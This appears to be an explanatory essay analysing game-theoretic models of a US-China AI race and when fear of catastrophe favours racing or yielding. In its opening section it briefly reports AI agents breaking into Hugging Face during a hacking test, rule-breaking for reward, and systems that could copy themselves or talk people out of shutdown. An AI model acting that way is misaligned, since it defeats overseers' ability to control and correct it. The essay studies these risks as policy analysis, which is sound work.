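# When greater fear of AI catastrophe makes a state race harder rather than yield

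## Why fear is usually expected to make a state yield

An AI race is a contest between states to be the first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any in use today. Writers on the subject nearly always have the United States and China in mind, although Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing yet. They distinguish two stages. Artificial general intelligence would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would surpass that, perhaps by as much as humans surpass frogs. "Advanced AI" covers both. Some strategists think the first country to build it could dominate the rest of the world, which is a strong reason to hurry.

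Hurrying to build advanced AI is dangerous because its builders might lose control of it. A state that takes this danger seriously can race, developing AI at full speed to build it before its rival, or yield, slowing down or stopping alone and letting the rival build it first. Most people's first guess, and the result of several published models, is that the more a state fears losing control, the readier it will be to yield. There is good theory behind this guess, but the theory rests on an assumption that fits two cars on a collision course better than two AI programmes.

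### Loss of control, and what safety costs

Loss of control stems from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. If designers state the objective badly, the system may pursue what they wrote instead of what they wanted. Training may also reward the right behaviour without showing why the system behaves that way, and goals that produce the same good conduct in training can lead to different conduct afterwards. Rendall and colleagues think that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite the investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

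An AI system need not be hostile to do harm. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. They also argue that people could not simply switch off a system far cleverer than themselves, since it could copy itself across the internet or talk someone into leaving it on. The likelihood of these scenarios is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

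Precautions against all this take time, so developers who skip them go faster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is an experiment built on a simplified race between companies. In each round a company takes either a safe step, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 and adds to its risk of a setback. After ten rounds, a company that always takes the unsafe step is 5 ahead of one that always takes the safe step. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that more safety means less capability. In its model, a state either pauses, with maximum safety, or races and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers were guesses, so it is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

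In the experimental race, the setback hits only the winner. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control over advanced AI a public cost because it threatens both the developer and the rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and likewise assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. The reasoning is that a national border will not contain a system that its own makers cannot contain.

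In this debate, "catastrophe" means only a loss of control over an AI system that ruins both sides, whoever built it. Its severity, C, measures how bad that would be for a state relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. At C = 4, a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.

### Three games between two states

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A state's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what its rival does. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If either has gone to their favourite, the other does best to join them, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory does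 not predict which shop they will choose.

Three small games turn up again and again in writing about states. In the tables, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), about two arrested robbers. Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives a version for AI. Two parties, say two states, each decide whether to set off recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one again. Going ahead is worth 1 to the state that does it and inflicts an expected damage r on both states. If both go ahead, the damage adds up to 2r. With r at 0.75 the payoffs are these:

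| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| A holds back | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A and B are each 0.25 better off going ahead than holding back, whatever the other does. So both go ahead and end up with −0.5, when they could have had 0 if both had held back. More fear solves the problem in this version. Going ahead brings a state 1 but adds r to the damage it suffers, so it is worthwhile only if r is below 1. At r = 1.5, another of Conitzer's cases, each state does best to hold back even if the other does not.

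The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used it to describe states that have no common authority above them to enforce a bargain. Hunters who trap a stag together eat well. A hunter who breaks off to chase a hare gets a small meal and leaves his partner with nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives payoffs that work equally well for two states:

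| | B keeps the bargain | B goes its own way |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the bargain | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A goes its own way | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a state here gains nothing by cheating a partner who keeps the bargain, but it may still go alone if it doubts that the partner will. A state that keeps the bargain gets 2 if its partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while going alone guarantees 1. It should therefore keep the bargain only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to do so. Some writers see the AI race this way, including Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025).

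In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to turn aside loses face. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* ranks a driver's preferences from best to worst: drive on while the other swerves, both swerve, swerve alone, crash. The prisoner's dilemma has the same ranking with the last two places reversed, so a prisoner should confess whatever the other does. Chicken has no such dominant choice, because a driver should do the opposite of what the other does.

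*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on these games, classifies races in AI capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. An actual AI race has elements of all three, so the choice of game strongly influences the conclusion before anyone estimates the risks.

### The Chicken calculation

The game of Chicken gives the clearest version of the idea that fear makes a state yield. A player who yields gets 0, while one who stands firm gets 1 if the rival yields and −C if the rival also stands firm, because then both crash.

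| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A stands firm | 1, 0 | −C, −C |

Suppose that A thinks there is a chance q that B will stand firm. If A stands firm, it gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −C with probability q. On average that comes to

(1 − q) − qC = 1 − q(1 + C).

Yielding gives 0, so standing firm is better only when 1 − q(1 + C) > 0, that is, when q < 1/(1 + C).

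The threshold is 20% at C = 4 and 10% at C = 9. Suppose two governments differ only in how bad they think a crash would be, and each sees a 15% chance that the other side will stand firm. The government with C = 4 drives on, because standing firm is worth 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.25 on average. The one with C = 9 swerves, because standing firm is worth 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. A state that fears a crash more will therefore yield at a smaller chance that the other side will stand firm.

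The table simplifies Norton's ranking slightly by giving a driver who swerves a payoff of 0 whether or not the other driver swerves too. If the humiliation of swerving alone is counted as a payoff of −0.5, the threshold at C = 4 rises from 20% to about 22%, but it still falls as C grows.

Scholars of nuclear crises reasoned this way for decades. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, presents threats as a payoff table in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg stressed that the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. C is therefore whatever a government believes it to be, and a government that comes to believe in a worse crash will yield sooner even if external conditions have not changed. This reasoning leads easily to the view that the state with the greater resolve wins a nuclear confrontation.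 Robert Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction) attributes that view to several earlier analyses and lists it among the inconsistencies that appear when those analyses are compared with a fully specified model. The simple rule takes the rival's likely conduct as given, but in a real crisis each side is trying to change the other's estimate.

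Recent models of AI competition reach a similar result in other ways. Roussel and colleagues find that once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough, relative to the prize and the capability gap, each state's best choice is to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk of disaster makes firms more likely to advance only as fast as safety research does, rather than race at full speed.

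### Where the danger goes when a state yields

The driver who swerves is safe, which is why the table gives that driver a 0. The other driver continues down an empty road and nothing further happens. The whole calculation depends on this, because fear of a crash is a reason to swerve only if swerving prevents the crash.

In an AI race, however, a state that stops may remove only one possible source of catastrophe. If its rival continues, the rival still reaches advanced AI and may lose control of it. The state that stopped would then suffer a catastrophe it did nothing to cause.

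Conitzer gives the example of two tenants who both like candles and share a duplex that the builders may have made from extremely flammable materials. If the house is flammable, one tenant's candles are enough to burn down the whole house, and a second set does not make a fire more likely. A tenant living there alone would never light a candle. But if the neighbour is going to light candles anyway, leaving one's own unlit does not make the house safer.

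Conitzer changes his earlier table so that the damage is r whether one state goes ahead or both do. Against a rival who goes ahead, a state now gets 1 − r if it does the same and −r if it holds back. In his example, where r is 1.5, those payoffs are −0.5 and −1.5. Going ahead is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of r, so at r = 10 the payoffs are −9 and −10. Greater fear therefore gives a state no reason to hold back if its rival will go ahead regardless. Fear still matters if the rival is holding back, because a state that goes ahead would then cause all the damage itself, like a tenant lighting the only candle. Conitzer thinks that two sensible tenants would leave all the candles unlit, and that people light them mainly out of habit.

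His tenants are equally dangerous to the house, but one of them could be careless. In 2023 Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of their work, described in Time a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One man reasons that sprinting might break the ice under everybody, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. Grace uses this to show how people talk themselves into disaster, and she thinks moving slowly could be the best choice even for one person acting alone. Still, the man has a point if Bob really is about to run, is clumsy, and would stay put if someone else ran first. Those three conditions decide whether the total risk of catastrophe is lower when a state races or when it yields.

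### Three things that people call fear

"Fear of AI catastrophe" can mean at least three different beliefs, and a government can hold any of them without the others.

A state may come to think catastrophe would be worse than it used to believe. Perhaps its advisers once pictured a wrecked economy and now picture human extinction. The severity, C, has risen, but no probability has changed. The Chicken calculation models this kind of fear, as do Roussel and colleagues when they make losing control more harmful while keeping the risk from racing at 15%. A higher C makes a state care more about choosing the safer option, but it does not determine which option is safer.

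A state may think the technology more dangerous in anyone's hands. A government might come to this view after its own best laboratory lost control of a system in a test, despite following every precaution it knew. The common danger is the extreme case, the chance that nobody, however careful, could control advanced AI. The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model is of this general kind, since the risk depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety research and not on which firm is leading.

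A government may also grow more afraid of an AI catastrophe because it comes to see its rival as more dangerous. It might learn, for example, that the rival has dismissed its safety inspectors or ordered its engineers to skip testing. The government's opinion of its own laboratories, and of how bad a catastrophe would be, need not change.

None of these models includes a belief of this last kind. Conitzer uses a single r for both players, and Roussel and colleagues give the same 15% to either state that races. In each model, greater fear means greater fear of a danger that both sides carry equally, so it is not very surprising that fear tends to produce restraint. But the public argument for racing is usually about the other side's recklessness. If a state believes that its rival is the careless one, and that yielding would leave the dangerous step to that rival, these models don't show whether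 greater fear of catastrophe would give it a reason to yield or to race harder.

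## Comparing the total risk of racing with the risk of yielding

People usually state the argument from the rival's recklessness in a sentence or two. In Time, Grace summarized it, without endorsing it, as the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may control the future. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports a fuller version from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that if people worried about safety try to slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. Someone else will then get there first, and whether the world survives will depend on how competent they are.

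Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a variant of this argument in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely partly because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. They object that he assumed Washington would want to do so.

These arguments are easy to confuse with a cruder one. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "better dead than Red". Officials who think this way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they cannot bear to lose to the rival. They would race despite the danger, whereas on Alexander's account the danger is the reason to race, so a more frightened state should race harder. Whether that conclusion holds depends on a few quantities that the informal versions leave out.

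### Giving each side its own risk

This comparison mostly uses Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a state's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe win by its rival, and −C for a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. In the model, both states run the same risk if they race, and a state that pauses may still win.

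Studying a careless rival requires three changes to that model, and Roussel and colleagues did not publish the results that follow from them. First, each side has its own risk. Second, if a state yields, its rival is certain to get there first. Third, racing carries a penalty, k, on the same scale as the other payoffs. This covers the money spent on racing and any other harm, such as a greater danger of war, which Rendall and colleagues count among the main risks of an AI race.

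The other quantities are probabilities. If both sides race, the state gets there first with probability p. Its own risk, a, is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The rival's risk is b if the state yields and leaves it to work unhurried, and b′ if the rival wins while somebody is racing it. Three outcomes are then possible:

| Outcome | Value to the state | Chance if it races | Chance if it yields |
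|---|---|---|---|
| The state wins safely | 1 | p(1−a) | 0 |
| The rival wins safely | 1−W | (1−p)(1−b′) | 1−b |
| Catastrophe | −C | p·a + (1−p)·b′ | b |

Multiplying each value by its chance and adding up gives the average result of each choice. Racing is worth

p(1−a) + (1−p)(1−b′)(1−W) − C·[p·a + (1−p)·b′] − k,

and yielding is worth

(1−b)(1−W) − C·b.

The gain from racing is the difference between them:

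p(1−a) + (1−p)(1−b′)(1−W) − (1−b)(1−W) − k + C·[b − p·a − (1−p)·b′].

A state should race if this is above zero and yield if it is below. The severity of catastrophe, C, appears only once, where it multiplies the last bracket, which is the risk of catastrophe if the state yields minus the total risk if it races. The bracket is positive when racing is the less risky choice, so increasing C strengthens the case for racing in that situation and weakens it when racing is riskier.

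A little algebra shows what makes the bracket positive. Since b is the same as p·b + (1−p)·b, the bracket equals

p(b−a) − (1−p)(b′−b).

If the state races, it wins with probability p, replacing the rival's risk b with its own risk a. It loses with probability 1 − p, after raising the rival's risk from b to b′. So greater severity favours racing exactly when p(b−a) exceeds (1−p)(b′−b). The risk the state removes by winning must be greater than the risk it adds by hurrying the rival and then losing, each weighted by its probability.

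If both sides are equally dangerous and the rival's risk does not change under pressure, then a, b and b′ are equal and the bracket is zero. Severity then has no effect on the decision. The same is true in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which models a race on similar assumptions.

### A state that races because it is afraid

Suppose the state has an even chance of winning a race (p = 0.5) and a 10% risk of losing control if it wins. The rival's risk is 20% if the state yields and 25% if it races. A safe win is worth 1 to the state if it wins and 0.5 if the rival does (W = 0.5), and racing lowers the state's payoff by 0.35.

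If the state races, its own possible win contributes 5 percentage points of risk (half of 10%) and the rival's contributes 12.5 (half of 25%), for a total of 17.5%. If it yields, the risk is 20%. Racing therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, even though it makes the rival more dangerous.

The rest of the formula pulls the other way. The chance of winning safely is worth 0.45, and the chance of a safe win by the rival adds 0.1875. From these the state must subtract 0.4, the value of letting the rival win safely without a race, and the 0.35 that racing costs. The result is −0.1125, so the gain from racing is

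−0.1125 + 0.025C,

which reaches zero at C = 4.5. A government that thinks catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2) is 0.0625 better off yielding. If its advisers persuade it that catastrophe would be ten times as bad, it is 0.1375 better off racing. Nothing else has changed. It still has the same laboratories and the same rival, and still expects to win half the time. In Chicken, the same change of mind would have made it swerve.

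If racing cost nothing, the gain from it would be 0.2375 + 0.025C, and the state would race however mild it thought a catastrophe would be. More generally, if racing costs nothing and lowers the total risk, it makes a safe outcome more likely and gives the state some chance of winning in that outcome, so even a state with little fear of catastrophe should race. Greater fear can turn a yielding state into a racing one only when racing costs enough to deter a state that isn't frightened. In this example the cost must be above 0.2375, nearly a quarter of the value of winning safely. If the cost is lower than that, the state would race anyway, and greater fear only strengthens its reason to do so.

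The example is also fragile because it depends on a gap of 2.5 percentage points between two guesses. If the rival's risk under pressure is 28% instead of 25%, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the threshold rises from 4.5 to 12. At 30%, the gap disappears and no amount of fear makes racing worthwhile.

Now suppose that the rival reacts badly to being raced, so that its risk rises from 20% to 35%, and that racing costs nothing. The state's own possible win still contributes 5 points, but the rival's now contributes 17.5, and the total of 22.5% is higher than the 20% from yielding. The gain from racing is

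0.2125 − 0.025C,

so the state races only until C reaches 8.5. A state that fears catastrophe less than that accepts the extra risk because it wants to win, as the officials do in the warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. A more frightened state yields, just as most people expect. Its rival is twice as dangerous as it is when left alone, and more than three times as dangerous when raced. Fear still tells against racing, because the race itself makes the rival so much worse.

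Both calculations assume that the danger ends once somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limits of their model, since a state that lost the race might go on to build its own system. This matters a lot to a state that races for safety, because it wants to win in order to stop its rival from taking the dangerous step. In the first example, suppose that a beaten rival might still build its own system and would run a 25% risk in doing so. If the chance that it goes ahead is more than about 22%, racing no longer lowers the total risk.

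### Danger that no builder could avoid

So far each side's risk has depended on how careful it is. Both sides also face a chance u that nobody could control the technology. The risks a, b and b′ then apply only if control is possible.

If control is impossible, the state suffers a catastrophe whether it races or yields, because one side or the other builds the system anyway. The choices differ only if control is possible, which has probability 1 − u. The state bears the cost of racing, k, in either case. So the gain from racing becomes (1 − u) times the other terms in the formula, minus k.

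In the first example, the gain from racing, before subtracting its cost, is 0.2375 + 0.025C. At u = 0.5 this gain halves, while the cost of racing is still 0.35, so the state races only if C is above 18.5, up from 4.5. The total risk is now much higher, at 58.75% if the state races and 60% if it yields, but racing reduces it by only half as much as before.

Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Suppose the state learns that its rival is more careless than it had thought, so that b is 30% instead of 20% and b′ is 35% instead of 25%. Racing now lowers the total risk from 30% to 22.5%, and the threshold falls from 4.5 to about 1.2.

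Greater fear of AI catastrophe can therefore lead a racing government to yield and a yielding government to race. Suppose the first government starts at C = 10 and is racing. It then comes to believe there is an even chance that nobody could control advanced AI. Its gain from racing drops from 0.1375 to −0.106, so it yields. The second starts at C = 3 and is yielding. It raises its estimates of the rival's risk by 10 points, and its gain from racing rises from −0.0375 to 0.1375, so it races.

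Grace uses two small games to make the point about common danger. In one, which she calls the suicide race, a player loses 1 unit by building, and everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. If one player's rival builds, that player loses 10 units by not building and 11 by building. When building makes ruin certain, a player therefore has no reason to build, even if the rival does.

In Grace's safety-or-suicide race, building uses 1 unit, and the chance of ruin is 50% if anybody builds. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes the other's 10 units. A player who stands aside while the rival builds therefore loses all 10 units, either to the disaster or to the rival. A player who builds as well loses 1 unit plus a 50% chance of losing 10, which is 6 on average. If the rival is not building, a player who builds loses 1 unit on average, and one who holds back loses nothing. Each player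 therefore does best to copy the other. With these payoffs, a player should stop copying a rival who builds once the chance of ruin goes above 90%, because building then saves less than 1 unit on average, which is less than it uses.

Grace's friends replied that it is worth racing against people who are going to build anyway, as long as there is some small chance that the world survives and their side would do a little better with the result. They are right if racing has no downside. A positive gain multiplied by a small chance of survival is still positive, so common danger alone never turns a racing state into a yielding one. But if racing has a real downside, the gain multiplied by that small chance must outweigh it. In the first example, with a 95% chance that nobody could control the technology, the state should race only if C is above 270.

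### Moving money from safety to speed

Governments often have to decide whether to move a little of their budget from safety to speed, rather than whether to race or yield. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, gives a rule for this decision. In its model, two developers each divide fixed resources between safety work and making their system more capable. Spending more on capability makes a developer more likely to finish first but less likely to finish with a safe system.

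Let s be the chance that the developer's own system is safe if it wins, and r the same chance for the rival. Unsafe AI is worth 0 to the developer, whoever builds it. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe win by the rival is worth α, some fraction of 1. On average the developer can expect

p·s + (1−p)·α·r.

If it moves a little money to speed, p rises by a small amount Δp and s falls by a small amount Δs. The developer gains Δp·s from winning more often, loses Δp·α·r because the rival wins less often, and loses p·Δs because its own wins are less safe. Dividing all of this by p·s gives the rule. The developer should move the money only if

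(Δs/s) ÷ (Δp/p) < 1 − α·r/s.

The left side is the percentage by which the developer's own chance of safety falls for each 1% rise in its chance of winning. The right side is how much worse off, proportionally, the developer expects to be if the rival wins than if it wins itself.

The post's scale sets catastrophe at 0 instead of −C, so converting to it means adding C to every payoff, which makes α equal to (1 − W + C)/(1 + C). With the figures from the first example and C at 4, α is 0.9, the developer's chance of safety is 90%, and the rival's is 75% when raced. The right-hand side is then 0.25. If a transfer of money raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%, a relative rise of 1%, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the developer's chance of safety by no more than a relative 0.25%. That would raise the developer's own risk from 10% to just over 10.2%.

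As C grows, α approaches 1 and the right-hand side falls towards 1 − r/s, which here is about 0.17. So a more frightened developer will give up less safety for the same gain in speed. But as long as its rival is more dangerous than it is, it will still give up some safety, however bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If the rival is safer, a sufficiently frightened developer should move money from speed to safety.

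The post also considers a reckless rival who is likely to win and likely to build something unsafe. The developer starts with a small chance of winning, which rises steadily to 50% as it moves money to speed. At 50%, it spends exactly as the rival does and is just as dangerous. It cares only about avoiding catastrophe (α = 1). A reader corrected an error in the post's published answer, and the author accepted the correction. On the corrected answer, the developer should shift money to speed only if its chance of winning is below 25%.

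The rival's recklessness does not change the developer's best budget. If the developer wins instead of the rival, the risk falls by the gap between their safety levels, so the developer wants to maximize that gap multiplied by its chance of winning. Moving its budget towards the rival's raises its chance of winning and narrows the gap, both at a steady rate, and the product is largest when the chance of winning is 25%. A more reckless rival widens the gap at every budget, but the product still peaks at 25%.

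Suppose the developer would be 90% safe if it kept its present budget, the rival is only 50% safe, and the developer has a 10% chance of winning. The total risk of catastrophe is 46%. If the developer shifts enough money to raise its chance of winning to 25%, its own safety drops to 75% and the total risk falls to 43.75%. If it keeps shifting money until it is only as safe as the rival, the total risk rises to 50%, which is worse than if it had kept its present budget. A careful developer has reason to race because it is safer than its rival, and racing flat out removes that advantage. The post also assumes that the rival does not become more dangerous under pressure, so these figures, if anything, understate the risk of racing.

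### Three ways to get the comparison wrong

The most common mistake is to compare only a with b, which ignores the chance of losing the race. An official may correctly say that the country's own laboratories would run a 10% risk and the rival's a 20% risk, and conclude that the country must race. But if the chance of winning in the first example is 25% instead of 50%, racing carries a total risk of 21.25%, against 20% for yielding, even though the state's own laboratories are still half as risky as the rival's. The state needs a chance of winning above one in three before racing lowers the total risk. In the second example, where the rival reacts badly to being raced, the state needs a chance above 60%. A careful state that is well behind has a weak safety argument for racing, however careless its rival is.

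People also forget that a race raises the rival's risk. A planner who puts that risk at 20% with or without a race will calculate the total risk of racing as 15% and conclude that racing removes 5 points of danger. In the first example it removes only 2.5 points, and in the second it adds 2.5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that the risk of losing control grows when development is very fast and less cautious. Rendall and colleagues add that a race takes time and resources from safety research and makes it harder for the two sides to cooperate on it. The same pressure acts on the state's own engineers, so *a* should be the risk they would run in the middle of a race, which may be much higher than the risk they would run with years to spare.

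The opposite error is to treat yielding as free of risk, as swerving is in Chicken. Someone who makes this error may reject racing simply because it carries a 17.5% risk of catastrophe. In the formula, this means setting b to zero, which makes the bracket always negative, so fear can only favour yielding. If the rival is going to carry on, the 17.5% has to be compared with the 20% risk that remains after the state stops. The 20% would be too high if the state's restraint made the rival likelier to stop as well.

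A state that yields can still work on safety, and one of Grace's models accounts for this. Two sides divide their effort between safety and speed, and half the value of one side's safety work passes to the other. In one case she tried, the rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. A player who also puts everything into speed has a 50% chance of being first, and one who puts everything into safety has no chance. In the model, the player does best by putting everything into safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning, although Grace thought the case sounded like one in which the player should race.

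She did not think much of her models and was mainly struck by how easily plausible changes to the numbers reversed the answer. The first example here is as easy to reverse. If the yielding state's safety research reduced the rival's risk from 20% to 15%, yielding would be safer than racing, and greater fear of catastrophe would give the state a stronger reason to yield.

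## How the choice of model decides what fear does

Grace reversed her answers by changing a few numbers. Changing a model's structure can also reverse its answers, which is the main reason published models of the AI race differ on what fear does. Most of these models assign both sides the same risk, so they leave out the careless rival who is central to the case for racing. In some models only the winner's carelessness can cause a catastrophe, while in others any racer's can.

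### Equal risks make pausing the safer choice

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, fear has the effect that most people expect. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. Pausing alone is less drastic than yielding, because the state that pauses may still build advanced AI first. Its chances depend on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on the uncertainty about what building advanced AI would take, σ.

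If both states make the same choice, the leader's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ) to 1, so the odds are even when neither leads. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by e^B, where B is the risk it accepts by racing, divided by σ. If that risk is 15% and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

A state that pauses alone when neither leads therefore wins 18% of the time. Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner who has paused runs no risk, so a catastrophe can happen only if the racing rival wins. The rival wins 82% of the time and then has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 12.3%. If both states race, the winner is always a racer, and the total risk is 15%.

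The direction of this result does not depend on the numbers. When all racers are equally dangerous, the total risk always reaches their common figure if both states race, and always stays below it if only one pauses. A state that minds catastrophe more therefore has more reason to pause, whatever its rival does.

How much fear it takes to make a state pause depends on whether its rival is pausing or racing. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1), neither side leads and σ is 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause once C is above about 1.6 when its rival is pausing, but only once C is above about 8.9 when its rival is racing. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption world. Above 8.9, both pause. Values in between give the Trust world, a stag hunt in which each state does best to copy the other.

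Both thresholds drop when there is less to gain from speed. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold of 8.9 falls to 5.9. If σ doubles, so that a burst of speed counts for less, it falls to 2.2.

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses while the state behind it races. This requires a large lead. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both race, it does best to pause however much it fears catastrophe, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind races unless C is above 3.9, since it has little hope of winning otherwise.

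Roussel and colleagues draw an optimistic forecast from this. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. They take these as signs that governments and the public think the cost of losing control (C) is rising, which in their model brings a moratorium closer. But some of this alarm may be about a particular country's carelessness. In the model, alarm can only raise C, so all of it brings a pause closer.

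### A careless rival is also a fast one

Roussel and colleagues do not model states that disagree about how bad losing control would be. They leave this to future work and conjecture only that such disagreement would affect whether a moratorium is rational. They also give every racer the same 15% risk. The figures that follow come from changing that assumption in their model and are not in their paper.

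Suppose that neither side leads and σ is 0.1 as before, but the careful state would run a 5% risk by racing and its rival a 30% risk. The paper works out the speed bonus only for a racer against a state that has paused, so it has to be extended to cover two racers. The simplest way is to let the difference in risk set the difference in speed. The careless racer then gains on the careful one as much as a racer with a 25% risk would gain on a paused state. This fits Rendall and colleagues' view that those who ignore safety may win the race.

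The careless side's odds of beating a careful racer are now about 12 to 1, and its odds of beating a state that has paused are about 20 to 1. If the careful state races, it wins 7.6% of the time, and the total risk is

0.076 × 5% + 0.924 × 30% ≈ 28.1%.

If the state pauses alone, it wins 4.7% of the time without risk, and the rival wins the rest of the time with a 30% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 0.953 × 30%, or about 28.6%. Racing is now safer, so greater fear gives the state more reason to race, but the difference is only half a percentage point. If racing raised the rival's risk from 30% to 31%, the total risk from racing would be 29.0%, and pausing would be safer again.

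The gap is so small because the rival's carelessness makes a win by the careful state more valuable but also unlikely. Winning after a pause also removes more risk than winning after racing. A paused win cuts the risk from 30% to zero, while a racing win cuts it only to 5%, a reduction of 25 points instead of 30. Racing is therefore safer only if the state wins more than 1.2 times as often by racing as by pausing. In general, the ratio must exceed b/(b−a), where b is the risk if the rival wins and a is the risk if the state wins by racing.

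That condition holds comfortably in the example, where the chance of winning rises by a factor of 1.6. It fails if σ is larger or if the careful state has a good lead:

| Situation | Wins if it pauses alone | Wins if it races | Total risk if it pauses alone | Total risk if it races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead, σ = 0.1 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 28.6% | 28.1% |
| No lead, σ = 0.25 | 23.1% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
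| Careful state well ahead (Δ = 0.5), σ = 0.1 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 3.6% | 6.9% |

In the last row, the careful state is so far ahead that it would win 99% of races against an equally careful rival. Pausing roughly halves the total risk, even though its actual rival is six times as dangerous as the state would be if it raced. A state that would win more than five times in six while pausing cannot make the world safer by racing, because racing would raise its chance of winning too little. The safety case for racing in this model applies to careful states that are level with or behind a careless rival, which are the states least likely to win.

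When W is 1, the state's gain from racing in the first row is about 0.025 + 0.005C before any penalty for racing, so it would race at every level of fear. With a penalty of 0.05, it would yield until C reached about 5.4 and race above that. The published model, with one assumption changed, can therefore produce a state that races because it is afraid. This happens only when the race is close and the rival's risk does not change under pressure, and even then each extra unit of severity adds very little to the gain from racing.

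### When severity cancels out

Tan looks at the last moments of a race, when two states are close to advanced AI and each must decide whether to deploy its system now or let the other deploy first. Tan measures everything in money, so the prize, V, can take any value, and C here is a sum of money, not a multiple of the prize. The follower's share of the prize, S, lies between 0 and 1, and the leader pays I to deploy. Both states run the same risk, a.

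The leader's average payoff is

(1−S)(1−a)V − aC − I,

and the follower's is

S(1−a)V − aC.

The follower deploys nothing and still suffers the catastrophe, so the term −aC appears in both lines. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives

(1−2S)(1−a)V − I.

A state prefers to lead when the prize V exceeds I/[(1−2S)(1−a)], where I is the deployment cost, S the follower's share of the prize and a the risk of catastrophe. This threshold no longer depends on C, the severity of catastrophe. With a deployment cost of 1, a risk of 10% and no share for the follower, the threshold is 1.11.

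The leader's payoff does depend on C. It is above zero only if V exceeds (I + aC)/[(1−S)(1−a)], which is 1.33 at C = 2 and 2.22 at C = 10. If the prize is 1.2 and C is 2, leading is worth −0.12 and following is worth −0.2, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It runs from 1.11 to 1.33 when C is 2, and from 1.11 to 2.22 when C is 10.

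In this version of the model, greater fear does not change the circumstances in which a state deploys. The lower edge of the region stays fixed, and the region widens because more of the same deployments now have a negative expected value. The widening therefore does not show that fear makes states race harder.

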